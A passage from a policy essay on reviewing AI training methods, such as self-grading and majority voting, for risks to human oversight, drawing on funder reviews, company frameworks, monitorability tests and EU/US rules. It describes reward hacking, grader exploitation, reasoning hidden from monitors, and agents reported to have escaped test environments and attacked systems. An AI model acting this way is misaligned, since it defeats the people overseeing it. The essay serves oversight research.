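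1. Applicants attach a short statement to their grant proposal. For each risk, they give a principle that researchers in their field should follow to reduce it, and a design decision that puts the principle into practice.
2. HAI judges the proposals on merit and forwards only those it wants to fund.
3. At least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal. One knows the broad field and the other brings a different perspective.
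4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying projects and asks some teams to respond.
5. The panel makes a recommendation. HAI takes the final decision and releases the money.

Bernstein and colleagues added the request for design decisions after early applicants named risks and then argued that they were unlikely.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked all six large-grant teams and ten of the small-grant teams to respond, and eventually supported every project. For 26 of the 35 small-grant proposals, panel members raised an issue that the applicants had not mentioned.

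In a survey, 58% of the researchers said the process had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, and Stanford's *Ethics & Society Review* gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. Interviews with 16 researchers suggest a more modest effect. Four of them (25%) could name a concrete change, including one whose team was considering rebuilding its whole project around privacy. Six more were at an early stage and expected the review to shape their work. The 25% is not far above the 17% that Nishi and colleagues found for flagged papers, but the two groups are too different to compare closely.

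Bernstein and colleagues evaluated their own programme and did not know what the researchers would have done without it. A few participants had applied partly because of the review, so they may have been unusually receptive to it. The interviews do support reviewing projects early, perhaps even earlier than this programme did. One researcher said the panel's comments could have changed the project if the team hadn't already collected its data.

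The programme has continued, with over 160 proposals worth more than $67 million in research funds (Stanford HAI, 2024). Bias came up in 80% of HAI projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. None of the common categories covers loss of oversight over a model. The nearest are errors by the tool (34%) and errors by its users (23%), such as a doctor trusting a diagnostic system too readily. The panel therefore considers whether people can supervise a finished product. But HAI has found it more productive to examine a technology in the setting where people will use it than on its own, and a general training method has no such setting.

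### A majority-vote proposal at Stanford

Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* offered up to $75,000 per project and listed "novel unsupervised" learning methods as a priority. A Stanford team's proposal in August 2026 to train a model by majority vote would have fit that priority, and the team would have had one page for its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) statement.

Stanford's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, which gives instructions to applicants, suggests four common risks to consider: unrepresentative data, a design process that leaves out the people affected, dual use, and harm to particular groups. A team working from these suggestions might write that its model could do worse in some languages than in others, but nothing in them would lead the team to consider what happens when the most common answer is wrong.

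The panel might still question the voting rule. In the first year, one team proposed AI tutors that would learn to keep students engaged over the long term. Before anyone built the system, panel members noticed that it could raise its reward most easily by concentrating on students who were likely to stay, at the expense of those likely to drop out. However, they found this flaw in the training signal while thinking about disadvantaged students, and a wrong answer to a competition mathematics problem harms no particular group. Whether anyone questioned the voting rule would probably depend on which computer scientist read the proposal.

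If someone did, the remedy would take little work. The team could have people solve 100 of the questions, keep those answers out of training, and compare them with the majority answers after every round. With a sample of 100, the margin of error is about eight to ten percentage points, so the comparison would reveal a collapse in accuracy but not a slow decline. The team could also promise to explain in its papers that a rising reward can hide a shared error. In the first year, a team working on stress sensors similarly agreed to explain the privacy features of its design in every paper.

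Researchers would learn how often the majority is wrong on hard questions only during the experiments. Bernstein and colleagues planned to check projects again through annual grant reports, but seed grants last one year, so the check would come when the work was over.

The simplest improvement would be to add a fifth suggested risk, with an example about a model that grades itself. One of HAI's cases suggests this could work. Researchers who wanted to predict the toxicity of new chemicals used the examples in the ESR template and realised that somebody could use their tool to design poisons, a danger that had never occurred to the drug company. They consulted policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and found the existing guidance inadequate. They went back to the panel, which began developing its own guidance on misuse in biomedicine.

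### Risk sheets for safety papers

Another approach is for researchers to review their own work. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes a sheet of 15 questions about existential risk, meaning risk that could permanently destroy humanity's potential. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote the sheet for safety researchers, because work that improves a safety score often also makes models more capable. They call this side effect a "capabilities externality" and want safety researchers to show that their work improves safety more than capability.

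Authors answer some questions in prose and others by ticking a box, and a tick usually counts against the work. In Question 10, they must describe a way their research hastens general capabilities or existential risk. Question 12 is whether the research helps progress towards any of a long list of goals, including self-supervised learning and "recursive self-improvement", in which a system repeatedly makes itself more capable.

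A team working on majority voting wouldn't need to complete a sheet, since its paper makes no claim to improve safety. If it completed one anyway, it would have to tick question 12 and could answer question 10 in a sentence. But it would tick question 7 only if its approach depended strongly on "handcrafted features, expert supervision, or human reliability", which Hendrycks and Mazeika count as a weakness. The team could leave that box empty, so its method would look better for lacking human supervision, even though that lack creates the oversight risk.

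Question 7 makes sense for a safeguard that fails whenever a tired person makes a mistake, but it is a poor question for a training method, because human error is a reason to add a second check rather than remove the first. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), which looks for contradictions in a model's answers, ticks the box for Question 7 and explains that people wrote most of the tests, which many readers would consider a strength.

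Researchers have used the sheets, though apparently not widely. Besides the paper on consistency checks, examples include *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) and *HarmBench* (2024), a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote the forecasting paper and *HarmBench*. All four papers claim some benefit for safety, as expected given the sheet's purpose, so they can't show how inventors of capability methods would answer. Nobody seems to have studied whether completing a sheet changed a project.

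The answers vary in quality. In the sheet on consistency checks, the researchers limit their claims carefully. They say that any benefit comes from detecting unsafe systems, and they refuse to endorse any design choices. The forecasting sheet contains a much longer chain of reasoning, in which better forecasts improve institutions' decisions, which lowers the risk of conflict, which slows the use of AI in weapons. An author could construct such a chain for almost any paper, but once it is published, critics can challenge specific steps.

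Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice on measurement would apply better to capability research than their questions would. They want researchers to report a method's effects on both a safety measure and general capability. A paper on majority voting could likewise report its benchmark gain alongside the share of majority answers that were correct on questions held back from training.

### Proposals from 2026

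Much of the recent writing on dual-use review of AI is about misuse, especially in biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), for example, cites interviews with 130 people, 76% of whom considered the misuse of AI in biology an urgent concern.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) proposes a review that comes closer to covering risks to oversight. It would sort research on deceptive AI into four levels, modelled on the biosafety levels that determine what precautions a laboratory must take. Reviewers would score a project on how many ethical principles it could compromise, how severe and reversible the harm would be, how many people it could affect, and how vulnerable those people are, and the worst score would set the level. At the lowest level, researchers would need only standard practice and documentation. From the third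 level up, they would have to develop ways to detect and reduce the deception alongside the deceptive system. At the fourth, which includes mechanisms designed to evade detection, they would also have to notify a regulator and have an outside security audit.

Starace and colleagues classify research by what it could enable, whatever the researchers intend. That is the right approach for training methods, since nearly everyone who invents one means well. Their rule about developing detection would also apply to these methods. A team that removes human labels would have to supply a test for the errors those labels used to catch. Reviewers would apply the system at the design stage, which is early enough, but it is still unknown whether two reviewers would assign the same project to the same level.

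But this review would not cover majority voting, because nobody would call it research on deception. Starace and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, pointing out that a framework limited to systems that researchers deliberately make deceptive would miss models that become deceptive while pursuing other goals.

*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) comes closest to a rule for models that change themselves. It proposes that institutional review boards require, as a baseline, "explicit, logged human authorization" for releasing a "self-modifying agent". The log would make somebody accountable, but authorization would come only at release, and the person who signs might not understand the agent's training.

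### An illustrative trigger list

None of these proposals includes a list of the features of a training method that should prompt a review of oversight. The following list is only an illustration. It borrows its form from the list of effects in the US dual-use policies:

1. Does the method remove or weaken an independent check on the model's answers, such as human ratings, an answer key or a program that runs code?
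2. Does it move the model's reasoning out of readable text, or make that text less informative?
3. Does it let a model alter its own training, for example by setting its own problems or rewriting the training code?

Researchers can mostly answer these questions from the design of the method. This avoids most of the argument over what is "reasonably anticipated", which complicated the review of pathogen research.

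A team that answered "yes" would only have to explain briefly in writing how errors could go unnoticed, under what conditions, and what measurement would reveal them. A specialist would review the project only if the team also planned or recommended using the method on one of the most capable models, or on questions whose answers people can't check. The 2014 US policy had a similar two-part test, for the agent and the effect.

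| Method | Check removed or weakened | Reasoning less readable | Model alters its training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judges its own answers | Yes | No | No |
| Majority vote | Yes | No | No |
| Reward from confidence | Yes | No | No |
| Self-set problems, checked by a program | No | No | Yes |
| Looped model | No | Yes | No |
| Faster optimiser | No | No | No |
| Better pretraining | No | Not by design | No |

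The three questions correctly exclude the optimiser from review. They also miss the last row, which is a serious gap because better pretraining lets models work out more without writing it down. A fourth question about capability in general would subject most of the field to review, so it would be more sensible to test finished models for this effect.

For majority voting, the answer to the first question is yes. The method would also meet the second part of the test, because Zuo and colleagues hoped to extend it to huge unlabelled datasets. A specialist reviewing the proposal would work through a case in which six of ten answers share an error and ask for a sample of questions with known answers, but would have no reason to stop the project.

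A team could evade the list by keeping a token check, such as human labels on one question in a thousand, and answering "no". Someone therefore has to verify the answers. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) argues from the history of biological research that the enforcer should be neutral, neither hostile to scientists nor made up of their patrons. Stanford's panel only partly meets that standard, since its members review their own university's research. It keeps initial comments anonymous to protect relations between colleagues.

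### Language models as assistants to authors

Authors could also get help from a language model before they submit. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) tested an assistant built on GPT-4 at NeurIPS 2024. For each of the 15 questions on the conference's checklist, the assistant received the paper, the authors' answer and the conference's guidelines, then suggested improvements. Authors voluntarily submitted 234 papers. Of the 78 people who completed a survey afterwards, over 70% found the assistant useful, and a similar share said they would revise their paper or checklist.

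Users who volunteer to answer a survey are likely to be more satisfied than those who don't. Of the 52 who described problems or gave other written feedback, 20 complained of inaccuracy and 14 said the assistant was too strict. Goldberg and colleagues found that authors could get a better assessment by having an AI rewrite their justifications with invented details.

The assistant checked compliance with the existing questions. It could have flagged the majority voting team's answer on broader impacts as thin, but the guidelines would have given it little reason to mention shared errors. The organisers also announced it only eight days before the deadline for abstracts.

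A more specific question might help a language model as much as it helps a person. *EthicAlly* (2025), which describes a prototype research ethics adviser for the social sciences and humanities, cites earlier tests in which language models missed crucial ethical issues. The testers could generally correct this by asking a specific follow-up question, such as how to design a consent form. Researchers at Stanford also wanted more specific questions. One engineer complained that the ESR prompt amounted to "what do you think is wrong?" and suggested asking directly whether a system discriminates on a protected characteristic.

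These trials don't show that language models can predict risks to oversight. A fair test would give a model the first papers on several training methods, with and without the trigger questions, and count how many of the later documented failures it predicted. The model's training data would have to end before anyone published those failures, because a newer model might repeat them from its training data. The test should also include harmless methods and count the false warnings.

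### What would happen to majority voting?

| Design | Early enough? | Includes oversight? | Relevant expertise? | Power to change the work? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's review | Yes | Not for training methods | Depends on the panel member | Yes, through funding | Missed, or questioned by luck |
| Risk sheet | No, if completed with the paper | Only indirectly | The authors' own | Little | Missed, since the sheet is for safety papers |
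| Levels for deception research | Yes | Only deception | Not yet clear | Yes, if an institution adopts them | Missed |
| Trigger list used by a funder | Yes | Yes | Depends on whom the funder appoints | Yes, through funding | Questioned |
| Checklist assistant | No | Only if the checklist does | Uneven | Only if the authors agree | Missed |

This comparison unfairly favors the trigger list, because its first question was written with methods like majority voting in mind. A better test would be a method that nobody has invented yet. The list's advantage over Stanford's current review is also small, and Stanford could adopt the three questions without changing anything else.

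### False alarms, delay, box-ticking and power

A trigger list could flag more papers than specialists could review. If 5% of ICML's 24,661 submissions in 2026 had needed specialist review, specialists would have had about 1,230 papers to read. With two reviewers per paper and five papers per reviewer, the conference would have needed about 490 specialists, nearly five times as many people as NeurIPS had for all its ethics reviews in 2021. The real share could be well above or below 5%, since nobody has counted. A funder would have fewer proposals to review, and the short written answer would filter out many of them. Bernstein and colleagues thought that a first reading by staff or junior researchers could halve the number of proposals that reached their faculty panel.

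Delay has been a smaller problem at Stanford than in pathogen research, where some projects have been on hold for more than a year. The panel's exchange with applicants takes one or two weeks. None of the researchers interviewed wanted a shorter statement, although nearly all said they wouldn't have time for a more burdensome process. Stanford HAI suggested to the National Science Foundation, a major US funder, that adding one or two reviewers to an existing merit panel might take less time than setting up a separate review.

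The complaint about box-ticking has more evidence behind it, including for impact statements. Barnett and colleagues suggested ways to improve ethics statements but worried that authors would treat even these suggestions as boxes to tick. According to Prunkl and colleagues, Britain's research funding body dropped the separate impact section from its applications because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project itself. Review at the funding stage can become box-ticking too. A Stanford engineer who went through several rounds with the panel called the last one "busy work" because the questions were never going to change the design.

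The best protection is for reviewers to ask for a measurement. An author can copy a paragraph about responsible use from another paper, but has to run an experiment to report how many majority answers were correct on 100 held-back questions. A careless team could still choose easy questions, so reviewers should also ask how it chose them.

The hardest objection is that reviewers could gain power over unpopular research. Of the 16 researchers interviewed at Stanford, 11 agreed to some extent that the panel should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, but five of those wanted it to exhaust discussion first. Others, mostly engineers, were more hesitant. One feared that funders would start to combine scientific merit with a score for social good, and another argued that a worrying outcome makes research more important to do. The panel rejected nothing in its first year, but at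 least one member wanted to veto several projects.

Bernstein and colleagues reply that researchers remain free to look for money elsewhere, though they recognise that this becomes less true as more funders adopt such a review. Reviewing for risks to oversight is also difficult because researchers have to do some self-training to study how it fails. A funder that refused every project with a "yes" on the list would block much of the work that revealed the faults of majority voting. Starace and colleagues similarly argue for permitting research on deception, since nobody can develop a way to detect it without systems to test. A funder should therefore normally respond to a "yes" by asking for a measurement, and refuse the money only if the team won't make one.

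## Who can review methods that companies do not publish?

Funders can ask a team for a measurement because the team needs their money, and conferences can ask because the authors want to publish. A company that pays for its own research and keeps the results to itself doesn't depend on either, so only its own staff, any outsiders it lets in, and governments can review its methods.

### Research that stays inside companies

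Nobody seems to have counted how much training research bypasses conferences, but indirect evidence suggests that companies hold back much of what goes into their most capable models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that laboratories rarely share data on pretraining loss, a basic measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan was publishing Anthropic's figures in reply to OpenAI, which had released its own a month earlier. Companies that rarely share this data are unlikely to publish the training methods behind it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the details of its training methods among the things the company may remove from public risk reports.

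Companies can also use models heavily before outsiders know much about them. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic had two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5, and that its researchers were already using the stronger one to write software and automate engineering. If training had made that model harder to supervise, the problem would have affected Anthropic's own research first.

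Companies publish some methods, as Meta's researchers did with self-rewarding models and the agent that improves search rankings. But the leading developers release much of their work on their own websites, including OpenAI's November study of monitorability and Kaplan's figures. Readers can learn from these posts, but no conference asks their authors about harms.

### What sets off a company's review

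The largest developers have each written a safety framework that names dangerous capabilities and the precautions that should accompany them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Anthropic's current version took effect in July 2026. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A third covers models with enough autonomy and enough access to sensitive systems to sabotage important work. The fourth covers models that could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or that appear to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

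Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any model it has publicly analysed, either from misalignment (pursuing aims its developers did not intend) or from automated research. A new training method therefore leads to an extra review only if Anthropic judges that it has produced a riskier model. An October 2024 version of these rules came slightly closer to covering training itself. It required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months of accumulated improvements to training after the pretraining stage, but these thresholds measured only how much training had changed, not in what way.

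Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the specific processes used to train its models were "somewhat unlikely" to have produced hidden and pervasive misalignment. It also describes a review before internal deployment and monitoring during training. Training processes are the right subject to examine, but the argument concerns models that already exist, and the public can't fully check it if the relevant methods are redacted.

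OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, hacking, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. At Critical, the company needs safeguards during development as well as before release.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires an assessment before the first external release of a new model. After a later round of training, the company typically checks whether the new version is materially more capable, and reassesses it if the gain could undermine the earlier case for its safety. The framework also has a threshold for stealth and situational awareness, which a model reaches when it can get around basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out a serious loss of human control. From then on, the company assesses the risk periodically and may add safeguards such as reading the model's chain of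 thought.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | The calendar, or a riskier internal model | A High or Critical capability | First external release, then material gains in capability |
| Does a new training method trigger review by itself? | No | No | No |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by a safety group | An unnamed "governance function" |
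| Precautions required for training to continue | A strong safety case, in some competitive situations | Safeguards at the Critical level | Adequate security for the model's weights |

### Who can stop a run

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the company's scaling policy, make the final decision on development plans. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission. The board and trust must approve the risk report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on a comparison with competitors.

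Anthropic's first policy went further. According to GovAI, it committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Since a February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic has promised delays in narrower circumstances. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model able to automate AI research and is clearly ahead of everyone else. Another is when every competitor with such a model can show strong safety measures and Anthropic can't yet match them. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. The company argues that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may well be true, but under the new policy, whether Anthropic must stop an unsafe run depends partly on what its rivals are doing.

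OpenAI has shown that a company can pause its own model development. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had also halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller runs. The company cited Astra and a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

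The same statement explains how staff can interrupt a run from day to day. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This is much faster than a funder or conference could act, but it adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever is monitored.

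Company employees hold these powers, and which employees hold them can change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. Google DeepMind doesn't name the body that decides. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, calls the governance section thin and objects that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

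### A self-grading run inside a company

Suppose one of these companies trains its most capable model with the method in which a model writes, answers and grades its own practice problems. Company reviewers would have large advantages over an academic panel. They could read the training code, compare the model's grades with human ratings after every round, and stop the run as soon as the two diverged. They would also know that the method was being used on a powerful model, which an academic panel would have to guess.

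The frameworks give them little reason to use these advantages to examine the grading. A method that works well makes the model more capable and could easily trigger a review, so capability thresholds are more sensitive to training methods than they first appear. But reviewers would mainly check whether the model could help make a weapon, attack a network or automate research. A model could pass all these checks while its grades drifted away from human judgement. Google DeepMind's stealth threshold comes closest to covering this problem, but a model can misjudge its own answers without hiding anything.

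OpenAI's alarms would probably also miss a model that gives itself high marks for wrong answers, because they are triggered by unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI's separate statement that it now trains its most capable models to exploit weaknesses in graders less often is more relevant. The company also wants stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and plans to revise its framework to cover training and deployment together.

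Reviewers' self-interest is harder to correct than a question missing from their review. The people who decide whether to stop a run are also responsible for the company's progress, and OpenAI acknowledged that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic tries to limit this conflict of interest by letting staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and by showing the full risk report to at least 200 employees. Any of them could object that a method lacks an outside check, but the policy would not require the company to add one.

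### A monitorability test as a gate

One remedy is to make a fall in monitorability a reason for review, whatever happens to capability. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues in general terms that developers should not make models more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise them. A company could turn this into a test for each major change of method:

1. Train two copies of a model from the same starting point, one with the old method and one with the new.
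2. Give both the same tasks, including some with a secret instruction to misbehave, such as hiding a flaw in a program.
3. Have a monitor, usually another AI model, read each copy's reasoning and actions, and record how much of the misbehaviour it catches at a fixed rate of false alarms.
4. Hold back the new method if the share caught falls by more than a limit agreed beforehand, until another form of oversight makes up the loss.

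The test needs a fair number of tasks. If a monitor catches 90% of the misbehaviour under the old method and 80% under the new one, with 500 attempts each, the ten-point drop has a margin of error of about four points. With 50 attempts each, the margin is about 14 points, and the drop could be due to chance. The company should also compare each new model with a fixed baseline. Otherwise ten successive changes could each lower the catch rate by two points and pass the test, but together let an extra fifth of the misbehaviour go undetected.

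METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives a similar rationale in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). It suggests that measuring how well monitors perform could inform how much monitoring a powerful agent needs, and what kind.

OpenAI has published the closest thing to a test that compares monitorability before and after a change in training method. In its November study of how training and architecture affect monitorability, OpenAI called monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, the structured arguments it makes that a model is safe enough. But it measured monitorability only indirectly and presented the work as research, not as a condition for continuing a training run. Anthropic's August risk report usefully evaluates the company's own monitoring but does not make this before-and-after comparison. None of the three frameworks requires a company to make it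 when changing a training method.

As Kaplan summarises it, the proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is that each laboratory adopt common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a given milestone. Such limits would cover improvements in pretraining, which a list of risky features in training methods would miss. But pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so the other measurements would have to detect a switch to majority voting.

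A monitorability test would also miss some errors. If majority voting has reinforced a shared error, a monitor may miss it even when the model's reasoning is written plainly, so reviewers still need questions with known answers.

### Outsiders who look inside

Outside evaluators can offset some of a company's self-interest if the company shows them enough. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold, and it published that disagreement.

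Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review. In return, METR could disclose whether the company had used this right and whether any findings depended significantly on what it removed. This is a reasonable compromise for a judgement about overall risk. It works less well for a training method, because other developers can't check their own models for the same fault if the company removes the description of the method.

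METR has also examined several developers at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies shared internal models and non-public information. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, including unmonitored training runs. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

Reviewers get all this access only by invitation. Anthropic requires a full external review only if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and redacts too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve them. These rules are good protection against reviewers who favor the company, but they apply only if a review takes place.

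Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed making some of this compulsory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that losing control of a model depends partly on "how carefully it is trained" and on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold it back. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists principles for legislation from Amodei's essay, including auditing and embedded evaluators with access like that of employees. An evaluator who sat with a research team could ask about a missing check when somebody first proposed the method, while a reviewer who receives a report months later has to rely on somebody having recorded the omission.

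### What regulators can demand

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models must assess the risk of loss of control, which the code defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that describes the training method and how it differs from the methods used for their other models on the market. The code gives transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an example of an emerging safeguard.

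This covers training methods more directly than any of the three company frameworks. But the description accompanies a model that the company is about to put on the market, so it may come after researchers have chosen the method.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The company notes that its older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power. The same training run could therefore fall under one document and not the other.

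Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, which must cover training methods and the main design choices, and it can conduct its own evaluation of a model. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can use these powers to examine a training method, but usually through a model on the European market.

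It is disputed how far the Act's duties apply before a model goes on the market or into service. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. In October 2026 The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after agents from both companies had escaped test environments and attacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers such testing. Two provisions support the opposite view. The Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold for systemic risk, which the developer can know before training ends. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Neither provision would help much with a self-grading experiment that stayed on a company's own servers and never led to a product.

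Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as this month, which may test the dispute in practice.

In the United States, a June 2026 executive order lets companies voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly does not require a license. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare describes the overall result as a licensing system in practice.

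Both measures apply to models that companies have finished training. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether government testers ask how a company trained its model. A company could train with a self-grading method for months, use the model throughout its own research, and offer it for testing only in the last 30 days before release.
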